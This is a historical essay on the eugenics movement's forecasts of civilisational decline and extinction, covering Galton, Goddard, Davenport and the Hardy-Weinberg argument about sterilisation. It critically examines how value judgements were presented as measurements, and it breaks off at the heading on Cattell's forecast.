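# Lessons from the eugenics movement for expert claims about humanity's long-term future

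## What was eugenics, and what did its supporters predict for humanity's future?

Eugenics was a programme to improve human populations by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883, and over the next half-century biologists, statisticians, doctors and social reformers in many countries took it up. They wanted people whose inherited traits they judged good to have more children, and people whose traits they judged bad to have fewer or none. Many warned that if birth rates continued as they were, the inherited quality of the population would decline until civilisation collapsed, and some doubted that the human species would survive. Several governments passed eugenic laws, including laws for compulsory sterilisation.

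*Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) argues that human extinction was a favourite theme of the eugenics movement, and that people who study extinction today have to reckon with that ancestry. Extinction is now grouped with other existential risks, which are events that would permanently destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had (definitions differ). *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the start of an academic field devoted to these risks to the early 2000s. It connects much of the field's later growth with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

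### Origin and spread

Galton recalled in *Essays in Eugenics* that he had coined the word "eugenics" in his 1883 book, *Human Faculty*. It comes from a Greek term for "good in stock". He wanted a short name for "the science of improving stock", which he meant to cover the choice of marriage partners and any other influence that would help "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to win out over the rest. The definition doesn't specify what they had to be suitable for, or who would judge. *The eugenics debate isn't over* (Wester, 2020) explains that Galton also believed poverty, vagrancy and crime came from degenerate traits that parents passed to their children, which would make these social problems a matter of breeding.

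The programme had two branches. Positive eugenics encouraged births among people "of good stock"; Wester gives the example of the "fitter family" contests held across the United States. Negative eugenics discouraged or prevented births, mostly by coercion, among the "unfit", who included the poor, criminals and the "feeble-minded". Feeble-mindedness was the period's term for supposed inherited mental deficiency, and officials applied it to people for being poor or behaving in ways they disapproved of, as well as for scoring low on tests.

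The eugenics movement began in Britain, and the United States, Germany, Brazil and Scandinavia followed. Academics from the United States, Belgium, France, Italy and Germany attended the Eugenics Education Society's 1912 international congress in London, according to Labour Affairs' *The Eugenics Congress, London 1912*.

Supporters of eugenics held a wide range of political views. Harper writes that many early eugenicists saw their work as part of the struggle against capitalist inequality. *Eugenics and heredity*, by the biologist Julian Huxley (1924), made the case for eugenics in the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly. According to Harper, American eugenics drew on economic anxiety and hostility to immigrants. Anthony Ludovici, a British translator of Nietzsche, thought "controlled and legalized infanticide" preferable to birth control. Huxley, by contrast, dismissed the supremacy of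 the Nordic race as "a myth like any other myth".

Eugenics had broad support, but there was no general agreement on it. As late as 1936, Huxley complained in *Eugenics and Society* that most people mistrusted or neglected eugenics and that most scientists hardly considered it a science. As a campaigner, he had reason to stress how much remained to be done, and several countries already had sterilisation laws in force. Still, his complaint is evidence against the idea that everyone believed in eugenics at the time.

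### The argument for decline

Eugenicists disagreed about race, about class and about remedies. The forecast of decline nevertheless had a fairly stable shape:

1. Children inherit valuable traits, above all intelligence and character, from their parents.
2. People who lack these traits have more children than people who possess them.
3. Medicine and welfare weaken natural selection, because they keep alive people who would once have died before having children.
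4. The average quality of the population therefore falls from generation to generation.
5. Civilisation depends on that quality.
6. Civilisation will therefore collapse unless society controls who has children.

The statistician Karl Pearson tried to quantify the first three premises. Cain, in *Pearson (1909) The Groundwork of Eugenics*, summarises a lecture in which Pearson reported high correlations between relatives in mental as well as physical traits. For the second premise, Pearson used tables from New South Wales and Denmark, in which the industrial classes had far more children who survived to fifteen. This is differential fertility, a difference in the average number of children between social groups. Pearson also calculated that over 70 per cent of children died early when a parent had died early from constitutional defects, compared with 30 per cent when the parent was long-lived.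 He concluded that natural selection accounted for at least 60 per cent of deaths. But parents and children share a house, a diet and each other's infections, so the comparison cannot by itself separate heredity from poverty. Pearson did insist that eugenicists measure the relative influence of nature and nurture before attempting any practical policy.

Pearson took his evidence for the third premise from medicine. Cain's *Pearson (1912) Darwinism, Medical Progress and Eugenics* summarises a 1912 lecture in which Pearson showed pedigrees of families with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. Some mothers in these families needed Caesarean sections to give birth. He argued that selection had once kept such conditions rare and that they were now becoming more common.

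*Tantalus*, a short book by the Oxford philosopher Schiller (1924), contains all six premises. Schiller held that human beings had stopped improving biologically some thirty thousand years ago, once tribes became organised enough to keep their weaker members alive. He thought modern society made matters worse by promoting able people from every class into classes that had too few children to replace themselves. He compared this to a dairyman separating the cream from the milk and then throwing the cream away. In his view, medicine, charity and better obstetrics added to the damage by saving the weak. He regretted that people moved by the appeal of "baby-saving" never reflected "whether the particular baby is worth saving".

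Schiller claimed that the highest classes replaced only half their number in each generation. At that rate, without recruits from below, a group of 1,000 shrinks to 125 in three generations. The arithmetic is correct, but the decline matters to a whole nation only if those classes hold a large share of its inherited ability, and Schiller had little evidence that they did. He admitted that the concentration of talent his theory predicted at the top was hard to trace, and blamed the idle upbringing of rich children. This explanation weakens his argument, because if upbringing can waste so much ability, a shortage of able people need not come from heredity. His other evidence was that the First World War had produced no great general or statesman.

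The word "quality" raises a further difficulty, which three terms help to describe. A value judgement is a claim about what is good, bad, better or worse, such as "a quiet street is better than a lively one", and evidence alone cannot settle it. A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. Calling a neighbour rude, for example, both reports how the neighbour behaved and condemns it. A mixed claim is an empirical claim in which a value judgement defines at least one of the variables, as in "children who sleep too little behave badly the next day". A teacher can record hours of sleep and classroom incidents, but somebody must first decide which conduct counts as bad.

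The fourth premise is a mixed claim. A census can show which families have more children, but calling the result a fall in quality requires a judgement of worth. "Fit" is a thick concept, and so is "dysgenic", the eugenicists' word for a trend they thought would worsen a population's inherited qualities. Schiller conceded with unusual frankness that nobody yet knew "what would be the best obtainable type" of human being, and proposed to start from "a pretty shrewd suspicion" that the feeble-minded, the sickly and the insane were undesirable.

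### Warnings of collapse and extinction

The argument predates the First World War. *The Proposition Stated* (1912), an American text, declared that "the race is surely and steadily degenerating" and asked whether society must fall as earlier civilisations had. Harper quotes or summarises five prominent British thinkers who took up the theme between the wars: J. B. S. Haldane, Schiller, Leonard Darwin, Ronald Fisher and Julian Huxley. The original texts support Harper's general account, though not every detail. Haldane, Darwin and Fisher wrote about the fate of civilisation, while Schiller and Huxley extended the warning to humanity itself.

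Haldane, a geneticist, is the least straightforward case. His *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* began as a lecture in 1923 and came out as a book the next year (Pinteric, 2025, *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*). In it, Haldane imagines "a rather stupid undergraduate" writing an essay 150 years in the future. The student claims that without ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the body, "civilization would have collapsed within a measurable time" because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Harper presents the student's words as Haldane's own opinion. The student also calls the early eugenicists' biology very crude, and mocks them for the classes they "somewhat gratuitously regarded as undesirable parents".

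In his own voice, Haldane called such a use of ectogenesis "neither impossible nor improbable" and thought that selective breeding might one day change human character as quickly as politics changes institutions. But Schiller, who read the book when it was new, wrote that Haldane "despises eugenics". The sentence about collapse is better evidence that the forecast was familiar in 1923 than that Haldane believed it.

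Schiller's warning in *Tantalus* is starker than the line Harper quotes from it. That line, that humanity's future "has always been precarious", comes from a reassuring passage which says that people have always known enough to wreck themselves and have so far avoided it. Later in the book, Schiller wrote that civilised humanity must degenerate, and that the only question was "whether the decadence of Man will leave him viable as a biological species". Destruction by war would be "more dramatic" than slow decay but no "more fatal". He thus treated differential fertility as a threat equal to annihilation. Yet he also called the danger avoidable and declined to predict whether humanity would avoid it.

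Schiller's remedy was gradual eugenic reform, with experiments and a willingness to reverse mistakes. Bertrand Russell had already objected, in a companion volume, that rulers would misuse any such scheme and treat dissent as proof of imbecility. Schiller replied that eugenics imposed quietly from above would never work, and that only an educated and enthusiastic public could carry it through. His reply addresses Russell's fear of a ruling clique but does little to protect dissenters from an enthusiastic majority.

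Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin, led the Eugenics Education Society. Harper reports that in 1925 Darwin predicted that civilisation would collapse through biological decay unless eugenic measures curbed reproduction among people he considered unfit. According to a newspaper report reprinted on the website Afflictor, Darwin said in a speech that he could find no facts to refute "the theoretical conclusion" that the inborn qualities of civilised communities were deteriorating, and so the process would "inevitably lead in time to an all-around downward movement". The absence of refuting facts is weak grounds for calling a decline inevitable, since nobody may have tested the theory.

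In a letter to *The Spectator*, Leonard Darwin (1923) described listeners who felt strong sympathy for the suffering of "all the mass of mankind in the future" and believed that eugenic reform could lessen it. He added that their sympathy was not usually strong enough to make them pay a subscription of a guinea a year.

Darwin helped Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, start his career. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, during the First World War Darwin found £100 a year to pay Fisher to spend a quarter of his working time on the Society's business or on eugenic research. In 1926 Fisher published an essay asking whether eugenics could solve the problem of the decay of civilisations. Harper says he argued in it that guided evolution might permanently protect society from disaster. The historian Aylward finds that the same theory of decay underlay Fisher's campaign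 for family allowances, which Fisher hoped would raise the birth rate of the middle and upper classes. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* points out, against some recent critics, that the chapters on civilisation in Fisher's later book *The Genetical Theory* concerned class and not race.

Even people who shared the argument disagreed about where to draw the line between better and worse stock. Fisher complained in an early talk that "the most valuable classes" had a lower birth rate than the general population. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, which quotes the talk, adds that Fisher's "lower classes" included skilled labourers. Schiller had counted most skilled workers among the desirable part of the nation, whose families he thought were too small. A skilled worker's large family would therefore be undesirable by Fisher's classification and desirable by Schiller's, and birth statistics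 could not have settled which classification was right.

Huxley gave his warning in the Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society on 17 February 1936. Harper quotes him as saying that "humanity will gradually destroy itself", but in the printed text he predicted this would happen if the "relentless process is not checked". To check it, Huxley wanted to identify "genetically inferior stocks" with more certainty and make superior stocks reproduce faster. He thought neither was possible without changing the social system, so he urged eugenicists to treat social reformers as allies.

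Huxley also told his audience that eugenics was the most comprehensive of all outlets for altruism and the one "of longest range", and that it would become part of the religion of the future. He applied the same long-range thinking to Nazi Germany. He expected many people to defend its recent eugenic measures even if some were "crude and unscientific". He replied that a policy that led in the end to overpopulation and war would be dysgenic, and that "in matters of evolution we must, I think, take the long view". This objection concerns the inheritance of later generations, so it would have applied equally if the German measures had harmed nobody then alive.

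## How did judgements of human worth come to look like measurements?

Eugenicists needed a way to rank people in order to call one class's low birth rate a loss of quality. They built several rankings in the first years of the twentieth century, all in much the same way. They chose traits they valued, assumed everyone else valued them too, and treated them as a natural category. They measured something easier to observe, such as wages or success at school tasks, and took the result to be inherited. Then they added up the individual results to get the quality of a population. A reader who saw only the final figures would have had trouble finding the judgement behind them.

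### Galton's list of agreed qualities

Galton knew that the "good" in "good in stock" needed explaining. In *Eugenics*, his address to the Sociological Society in London on 16 May 1904, he proposed to leave morals out of the discussion as far as possible (Galton, 1904). He thought it almost hopeless to decide whether a person's character as a whole was good or bad, and he believed the answer varied from one civilisation to another.

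Galton explained himself with a fable in which a wise sparrow or rat asks the zoo animals at night for their views on morality. Predators and prey disagree, most fish see no merit in maternal affection, and the cuckoo protests against it. Yet all of them accept that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and well fitted than ill fitted for their part in life. Galton thought people agreed in the same way, and wrote that nearly everyone except "cranks" would look for health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition when picking out the best specimens of a class. Eugenics would ensure that the best specimens of each class or sect represented it, and would then leave them to work out their common civilisation in their own way.

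Most people prefer health to sickness, as in the fable, but they can want to be healthy without believing that sick people should have fewer children. The phrase "well fitted for their part in life" also takes the part for granted. A sheepdog is well fitted for herding because shepherds want sheep herded.

Galton's tolerance of different ideals didn't last to the end of the paper either. He trusted the community to refuse representatives of criminals and of others "whom it rates as undesirable". A little later he said that eugenics aimed to make "the useful classes" contribute more than their share to the next generation. He also wanted a register of "thriving" families, whose children had risen well above their former classmates. In the version that the Society published, he returned to the moral question he had set aside when he asked why each family deserved the title, so as "to distinguish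 worthy from unworthy success".

Several people who heard or read the paper objected, and the Society printed their comments with it. The novelist H. G. Wells doubted that health, energy and ability were simple qualities, and suspected that many criminals were the brightest and boldest members of families living in impossible conditions. Galton had once used the number of judges and bishops in a family as a test of its ability. Wells replied that a judge's sons might just know more about how to get on in the profession. He still supported eugenics, and ended by recommending "the sterilization of failures", but he didn't explain how to identify them.

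Benjamin Kidd, a writer on social evolution, questioned whether people agreed on what made an individual fit. He gave the example of a beehive, where a eugenicist would have condemned the queen for doing nothing but breed and the workers for their undeveloped bodies, although the hive owes its success to both. Kidd also recalled that Galton had once ranked the intellect of other races far below that of Europeans, using data that most people now accepted were insufficient. He said it would have been "awkward" if anyone had acted on the ranking at the time. He feared that eugenics might bring back old tyrannies in the name of science.

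Other critics questioned the stand-ins. The journalist J. M. Robertson observed that families often thrive because they are unscrupulous, or because they have capital to start a business. W. Leslie Mackenzie, a Scottish public health doctor, wouldn't assume that the wealthier classes were also biologically superior. He said the effects of upbringing hid inherited capacity so thoroughly that nobody could tell how much each had contributed to a given person. He gave tuberculosis as a warning. While people believed it was hereditary, patients had little reason to look for a cure, and the movement against it spread round the world only after that belief weakened.

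According to the Society's record of his reply in *Eugenics*, Galton (1905) said that much of this might have been appropriate forty years earlier, but that accurate measurement of heredity had made it "quite obsolete". Measurement could show how strongly a trait ran in families, but not which traits deserved to spread, which was what Kidd had asked. Galton answered Kidd that drones would have selected the best drones. But he had just proposed favouring some classes over others, which is more like choosing between drones and workers.

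### A scale of civic worth

Galton had already put human worth on a numerical scale in 1901, in a lecture to the Anthropological Institute. He called it "civic worth" and included character, disposition, energy, intellect and physical power in it. He assumed it followed the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that results when many small causes combine. Men's heights follow this curve closely, with most men near the average and very few at the extremes.

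Galton's unit was the distance above the average that a quarter of the population exceeds. The men in his data had an average height of nearly 5 feet 8 inches and the unit was about 1¾ inches, so a man three units above the average stood about 6 feet 1¼ inches tall. Galton named the bands above the average R, S, T, U and V, and those below it r, s, t, u and v. Out of every 10,000 people, the normal curve puts 2,500 in R and only 35 in V. He then described the civic worth, "however that term may be defined", of men in bands U and V as notably superior to the crowd's. He could measure height with a ruler, but he had no instrument for civic worth. The curve couldn't make up for that, because its proportions are the same for any normally distributed quantity.

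Galton took the real people for his classes from Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted inhabitants mainly by their earnings and the regularity of their work. He thought Booth's groups corresponded "not unfairly" with ordinary ideas of civic worth. He rearranged the groups as follows.

| Galton's class | Booth's groups, as Galton divided them | Londoners per 1,000 | Normal curve per 1,000 |
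|---|---|---|---|
| T and above | Everyone above the lower middle class | 100 | 89 |
| S | Three-quarters of the lower middle class and best-paid workers | 150 | 161 |
| R | The rest of that group, and half of the workers on standard wages | 250 | 250 |
| r | The other half of the workers on standard wages, and a quarter of the poor | 250 | 250 |
| s | The rest of the poor | 150 | 161 |
| t and below | The very poor, "loafers" and criminals | 100 | 89 |

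Galton produced much of the close match himself. The survey put 200 people per thousand in the group above the standard wage-earners and 227 in the group below them, and Galton used 200 for both. He also cut groups in two at points Booth hadn't marked, arguing that Booth's classes blended into each other and so allowed him "slight liberties". Anyone who ranks a population by any standard can divide it into groups of the sizes a normal curve requires, so the fit was no evidence that civic worth was a single quantity or that wages rose with it. Yet Galton concluded from it that the classes from t downwards, roughly the poorest tenth of London, were "undesirables".

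Galton took his figures for the inheritance of civic worth from research on height. He had found that the children of very tall or very short couples differed from the average by about two-thirds as much as their parents did, and he used the same fraction for civic worth. By his calculation, 35 couples in class V would have six class V sons, while 2,500 couples in class R would have three. This made each V couple 143 times as productive of V sons as each R couple. The research on height was competent and the division is correct, but nobody had observed the civic worth of any parent or child.

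Galton also wanted to add up people's worth in money. The statistician William Farr had valued the average baby of an Essex labourer's wife at five pounds, by subtracting the cost of the child's keep from its likely earnings. Galton supposed that the same method would value a baby of a still rarer class, X, in thousands of pounds. An actuary could then total the value of the children that 100 chosen couples would have, which would tell the nation how much to spend on encouraging those couples. Such a total needs a common unit for every kind of human worth, and Farr's method supplied one by counting only what a person earned and consumed.

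Galton admitted that he hadn't yet made these estimates to his own satisfaction. He made a larger admission later in the lecture, after he had calculated how parents passed on civic worth. He suggested that universities give diplomas to students of high civic worth, but said that somebody would first have to write acceptable definitions of it because it took many forms.

### Feeble-mindedness and the Binet test

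Unlike civic worth, which remained a lecturer's idea, feeble-mindedness became a diagnosis that doctors, officials and eventually courts acted on, and it could be expressed as a score on a test.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published the test in 1905. It consisted of short tasks, which they later grouped by the age at which most children could do them, so that an examiner could assign a child a "mental age". Matthew Barker, writing for the Eugenics Archive, explains that Binet designed the scale to predict success in French schools, and that little if any evidence connected its results with hereditary intelligence. Binet wanted to find pupils who needed special teaching, which makes sense only if teaching can help them.

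Henry Goddard used the test for nearly the opposite purpose. He ran the research laboratory at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for children whom doctors or officials had labelled feeble-minded. He invented the word "moron", from the Greek for foolish, for people with a mental age of eight to twelve. In *The Kallikak Family*, Goddard (1912) argued that people with the severest disabilities weren't society's greatest problem, because they never became parents. Morons did, he argued, and because they looked normal, teachers and neighbours kept hoping they would turn out well.

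His main example was a young woman he called Deborah Kallikak, whose real name was Emma Wolverton. She had entered Vineland in 1897, aged eight, after two of her mother's husbands refused to support her. The stated reason was that she did badly at school and "might possibly be feeble-minded". According to reports from the next fourteen years, she read music and played second cornet in about twenty-five band pieces. She made and embroidered her own clothes, built a large chair with only a little help, taught another resident to upholster one, and sometimes took charge of a group in another cottage. She was poor at reading, spelling and arithmetic, and in four Binet tests between April 1910 and October 1911 she scored at the level of a nine-year-old.

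Goddard accepted the test result and explained away the evidence against it. When her teachers wrote that she could do better if she paid attention, he took it as a sign that they couldn't bear to admit she was feeble-minded. He predicted that if she left the institution she would at once lead a "vicious, immoral, and criminal" life, though the Binet tasks gave no evidence for this. She had failed to define words well, reassemble cut-up sentences and recognise money, and she had lived since childhood in a place where she had little need of money. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, she spent nearly her whole life in institutions, and recent investigations show that she wasn't what people now call intellectually disabled.

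The Vineland examiners may well have scored every task correctly, but scoring a test is different from interpreting the score. Barker makes this distinction about Charles Clarke, a Toronto psychiatrist who diagnosed feeble-mindedness from intelligence tests and often recommended preventing people who scored under 70 from having children. Clarke could read a patient's score without making a value judgement, but he didn't have the evidence he needed to treat it as a measure of hereditary intelligence. Barker adds that values had helped to settle what "intelligence" meant before anybody was tested. Wolverton would have had a different mental age if Vineland had tested music and carpentry.

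### The Kallikak family

Goddard wanted to prove that her condition came from what he called "bad stock". His fieldworker Elizabeth Kite spent two years tracing her relatives and found what looked like a natural experiment. A Revolutionary War soldier from a good family, whom Goddard called Martin Kallikak, had fathered a son with a "feeble-minded" girl he met in a tavern, and had later married a respectable Quaker. Goddard counted 496 descendants of the marriage and called all of them normal. He counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl, and classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal.

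That leaves 291 people, about three-fifths of the tavern girl's line, whom he couldn't classify or knew nothing about. He wrote that a larger group, which included the families her descendants married into, contained 1,146 people. Of these, he listed 262 as feeble-minded, 197 as normal and "the remaining" 581 as undetermined, but those numbers add up to only 1,040.

The greater difficulty is how Goddard and Kite knew that anyone was feeble-minded. Kite gave Binet tests to the descendants she could find in local schools, but most of the others were adults or long dead. Goddard judged earlier generations by how they had lived, whether they had earned a living, how they had brought up their children and what the neighbours said. He thought a missing marriage record was often significant. He wrote that an experienced fieldworker could infer the condition of people she had never met if others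 described them in the same language they used for people she had met.

Kite also diagnosed by sight. She visited one family in February in the back shed of a tenement. Their clothes were scanty, and the children seldom went to school because they seldom had shoes. She decided from the father's face that he had the mind of a child, and she needed only "a glance" to judge the mentality of a boy left deaf by scarlet fever. She wrote that families like this one showed the futility of compulsory schooling.

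Poverty and sexual conduct became symptoms in this way. On Goddard's charts, a black square or circle with an F meant feeble-minded, and small letters beside it recorded whether the person was alcoholic, criminal or "sexually immoral". He presented such conduct as a result of mental defect, but also used it as evidence of the defect. He reported that 52 of 56 girls on probation from a Massachusetts reformatory were feeble-minded, and said that their failure to behave sensibly in the homes found for them "of itself, pointed toward feeble-mindedness". A high rate of misconduct among people diagnosed partly because of their misconduct is weak evidence that mental defect caused it.

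Goddard judged the same behaviour differently in the respectable line. That line included two alcoholics, both doctors, and one "sexually loose" man. He called these three "somewhat degenerate" but "not defective". He wrote that Martin, who had fathered a child in a tavern and ignored the child, had strayed "in an unguarded moment".

Contrary evidence was unlikely to change Goddard's mind. He noticed that in several of the poor households, the only clearly normal children were those whom good families had taken in. He called this "certainly significant", then suggested that they might have been high-grade morons whom untrained people had mistaken for normal. When another adopted girl did badly, he took this as evidence against the influence of upbringing. Wolverton's two youngest half-siblings tested normal for their ages, but he expected them to develop the defect later. He also claimed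 that the two family lines had lived in practically the same environment, although one owned large farms and the other began in a mountain hut.

The University of Kansas' *Professor's book refutes basis of classic psychology text* (2013) reports that the psychologist Michael Wehmeyer and his co-authors examined the family's genealogy and institutional records, interviewed descendants, and found no "bad blood". Wehmeyer described the Wolvertons as poor country people caught up in the industrialisation of America. Goodspeed Histories' *The Misuse of Genealogy* traces the mistake to Kite, who misunderstood a relative's story about the supposed soldier and the tavern girl. The comparison depended on the two lines having the same father, so without that story it was not a natural experiment.

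Goddard nevertheless moved from one family to the nation. "There are Kallikak families all about us", he wrote, and they were multiplying at twice the rate of the general population. This claim combined a birth rate with Kite's opinions of the people she had visited, but anyone who accepted it would have concluded that national quality was falling faster and faster.

### Davenport's hereditary units

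The American biologist Charles Davenport gave charts like Goddard's a stricter scientific form. He founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, and its fieldworkers collected pedigrees from families across the country. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas had shown that single hereditary units control some traits. A child shows a recessive trait only if it inherits the unit from both parents. If both parents show the trait, all their children will too, and if both are unaffected carriers, on average one child in four will. Davenport looked for such patterns in human families, and a few conditions do follow them. A single unit causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, though a child needs to inherit it from only one parent.

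Davenport applied the same approach to poverty in his 1911 textbook *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics*. He considered "shiftlessness" an important part of poverty, and sorted the members of two families into the very shiftless, the somewhat shiftless and the industrious. He reported that when both parents were very shiftless, hardly any of their children were industrious. As with Pearson's figures on early death, a shared home could explain the pattern just as well as heredity.

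"Shiftless" is also a thick concept, meaning that it both describes a man and judges him. Two doctors can agree on whether a man has Huntington's disease without agreeing on how he ought to live, but to record him as shiftless, a fieldworker had to decide how hard he should have worked and whether he could have found work if he had tried. Once she had entered her decision on the chart, it looked like any other observation, and Davenport could search for Mendelian ratios in it as if it were eye colour.

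He later proposed that a wandering impulse and a love of the sea, which he named thalassophilia, were each inherited as a single unit. He studied thalassophilia in the families of naval officers and, because the trait appeared in the men, concluded that its inheritance was linked to sex. But the navy did not take women as officers then, so his pedigrees would have shown the same pattern even if the officers' sisters had loved the sea just as much.

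### What stayed hidden when eugenicists stated their values

Eugenicists did not always hide these value judgements. Galton asked in public what "good" meant, and listed among the benefits of eugenics that the British would be better fitted for "our vast imperial opportunities", which was clearly not a biological finding. Schiller, too, had conceded that no one knew what the best type of human being was.

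An essay in The Conversation goes further in their defence. It credits Galton with combining statistics and careful observation on a new scale, and notes that critics have used standards eugenicists introduced to contest their conclusions. It therefore describes eugenics as a research programme with many false theories rather than a pseudoscience. This is a fair account of the work on height and family resemblance, which other scientists could check and correct. It doesn't cover the claim that casual labourers were undesirable, because no observation could have counted against that.

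Even the frank statements left out much. Galton claimed that nearly everyone agreed with his list of qualities, but he got this agreement partly by calling dissenters cranks, and he hadn't asked the people at the bottom of his scale. The list included "manliness". Alice Drysdale Vickery, a doctor who took part in the 1904 discussion, complained that the study of heredity dealt almost entirely with men. Galton had noted that certain burgesses' surnames had died out, and she asked what had become of their wives' names.

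Galton also didn't say how to weigh one quality against another, though any single scale of worth has to do this, so others had no weighting to dispute. People may agree that health and ability are both good and still disagree about how much illness a given talent makes up for. Robertson raised this problem in 1904, citing Newton and Voltaire, who were both extremely frail as infants.

In the preface to *The Kallikak Family*, Goddard admitted that he had made "rather dogmatic statements" and drawn conclusions that his data did not seem to justify scientifically. He explained that he had included them for the benefit of the lay reader. He asked scientists, but not the general public, to reserve judgement until he published the proof in a larger book.

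## Did the predictions of decline come true?

Most warnings of decline gave no date or quantity, so they were hard to prove wrong. Two forecasts were specific enough to check. One was that feeble-mindedness would almost disappear if feeble-minded people stopped having children. The other was that average intelligence would fall a few points each generation.

### How fast could sterilisation work?

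Davenport, who had looked for single hereditary units behind poverty and wandering, made the first forecast in 1912. He proposed segregating "mental defectives" and antisocial people in institutions during their reproductive years, and wrote that after one generation the "crop of defectives" would be "reduced to practically nothing". The historian Diane Paul quotes the forecast in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*. Also in 1912, the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett told the London eugenics congress that feeble-mindedness followed Mendel's rules strictly. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, he presented it as a promising target for elimination.

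Suppose they were right that a single recessive gene caused the condition. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Let q be the share of copies in the population that are harmful. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child gets two harmful copies with probability q², so that fraction of people have the condition. A further fraction, 2q(1 − q), are carriers, who have one harmful copy and no symptoms. This is the Hardy-Weinberg principle, which G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published independently in 1908.

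Now suppose that nobody with the condition has children. The parents of the next generation come from the other 1 − q² of the population. Among them only the carriers have the harmful version, and only half of each carrier's copies are harmful. The new share is therefore

q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

Taking the reciprocal of each side shows that 1/q grows by exactly 1 in every generation. After n generations, starting from a share q(0),

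q(n) = q(0) / (1 + n q(0))

If 1 person in 100 has the condition at the start, q(0) is 0.1, the square root of 0.01. The formula then gives these results:

| Generations | Harmful share of copies | People affected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 25 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 |

The proportion of people affected falls by about 17 per cent in the first generation. It takes about 22 generations to reach 1 in 1,000, or 660 years at thirty years to a generation, and 90 generations, or 2,700 years, to reach 1 in 10,000.

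Progress is slow because carriers hold most of the harmful copies. They hold 90 per cent of these copies at the start, and about four in five affected children have two unaffected parents. By the time only 1 person in 10,000 is affected, carriers hold 99 per cent. Officials had no way to identify carriers, so they couldn't have stopped them from having children.

### One equation and two policies

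The American geneticist Edward East pointed out the problem in 1917, and Punnett refined the calculation later that year. He started from an estimate that 3 people per 1,000 in New York State were feeble-minded, which implied that more than a tenth of the population were carriers. He stressed that elimination would take a long time, since even a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would need 68 generations, or more than 2,000 years.

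Ronald Fisher reached a more hopeful conclusion in "The Elimination of Mental Defect" in 1924. Paul explains that Fisher showed a few generations of selection would substantially reduce the condition if it was as common as people generally assumed. Fisher added that eugenics had never aimed to eliminate the last affected person. Leonard (2019), in *Sir Ronald Fisher, HIGHLY NEGATIVE EUGENICIST*, calls Fisher's statistics "very dodgy" and subjective. That is a reasonable complaint about any estimate of how many people were feeble-minded, but it doesn't apply to the formula. The table supports Punnett and Fisher equally, since selection takes 90 generations to make the condition very rare but only five to cut it by more than half.

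Many accounts nevertheless credit the equation with discrediting eugenics. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* states that the equation showed sterilisation "would never appreciably reduce" the percentage of mental defectives. Paul, drawing on work with the geneticist Hamish Spencer, argues that this history is wrong. Geneticists understood the calculation by the early 1920s, yet Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. East and Punnett both continued to support eugenics. The American geneticist H. S. Jennings, who did much to explain the equation to the public, admitted that preventing births would remove only a small proportion of the harmful genes, but wrote that "every case saved is a gain". A letter in The Spectator's *A Racial Danger* (1926) similarly granted that few feeble-minded people might have a feeble-minded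 parent, but argued that prevention could still be worthwhile.

The equation did change the debate. Paul finds that eugenicists largely stopped promising to eliminate feeble-mindedness in a generation or two, and that their opponents often argued that selection was too slow to be worth the effort. But as late as 1930, *A Note on the Sterilization of Mental Defectives* listed among the advocates' main claims that sterilisation would "greatly diminish, if not entirely eliminate, mental defect". Paul notes that she looked mainly at geneticists, and that doctors, social workers or politicians may have reacted differently.

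Geneticists could agree on the equation and still disagree on policy, because it gives the size of the benefit but not the harm done to achieve it. In a population of 10,000 in which 100 people have the condition, confining or sterilising all 100 would mean about 17 fewer affected people in a next generation of the same size. Jennings counted those 17 as a gain, but he didn't mention the 100 in his remark. Whether the benefit justifies the harm is a value judgement that a more accurate value of q wouldn't settle.

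### Why a single gene was the wrong assumption

The calculation also assumes a single recessive gene for mental deficiency, which some specialists doubted from early on. In 1913 and 1914 the statistician David Heron, a supporter of eugenics, published detailed criticisms of the American pedigree studies, including Davenport's. *The British Medical Association and the Prevention of Mental Deficiency* reports a 1925 medical discussion in which one speaker agreed that mental deficiency was inherited but regarded the recessive theory "with the gravest doubt".

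One reason for doubt was that the diagnosis covered poverty and disapproved conduct as well as low test scores, a mixture that no single gene was likely to explain.

Low test scores on their own don't have a single genetic cause either. Between 1904 and 1918, Pearson, East, Fisher and the Swedish geneticist Herman Nilsson-Ehle helped explain how smooth variation in a trait such as height can come from many hereditary factors with small effects. *An intelligent Scotland* (Deary, 2013) describes a modern test of this idea. Deary's team and their colleagues examined more than 600,000 sites in the DNA of older people in Scotland and England, and compared genetic similarity with similarity in test performance. They attributed 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability to a very large number of small genetic effects.

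Severe intellectual disability often has other causes. *Intelligence and Fertility* (1940) noted that it occurred in families of every level of ability. Single genes cause some forms, but those forms are rare. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948) put the usual upper limit for a single-gene defect at about 1 person in 5,000. At that frequency, according to the formula, the number of people affected would fall by less than 3 per cent in the first generation and take about 29 generations to halve. Many people with the most severe conditions never had children anyway, so sterilisation would have prevented even less.

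Selection can change traits that depend on many genes, as when farmers bred cows for milk yield. The 1948 article described this kind of inheritance as far more important for practical eugenics than single-gene defects. Eugenicists could therefore give up hope of eliminating feeble-mindedness and still fear that average intelligence was falling.

### Cattell's forecast

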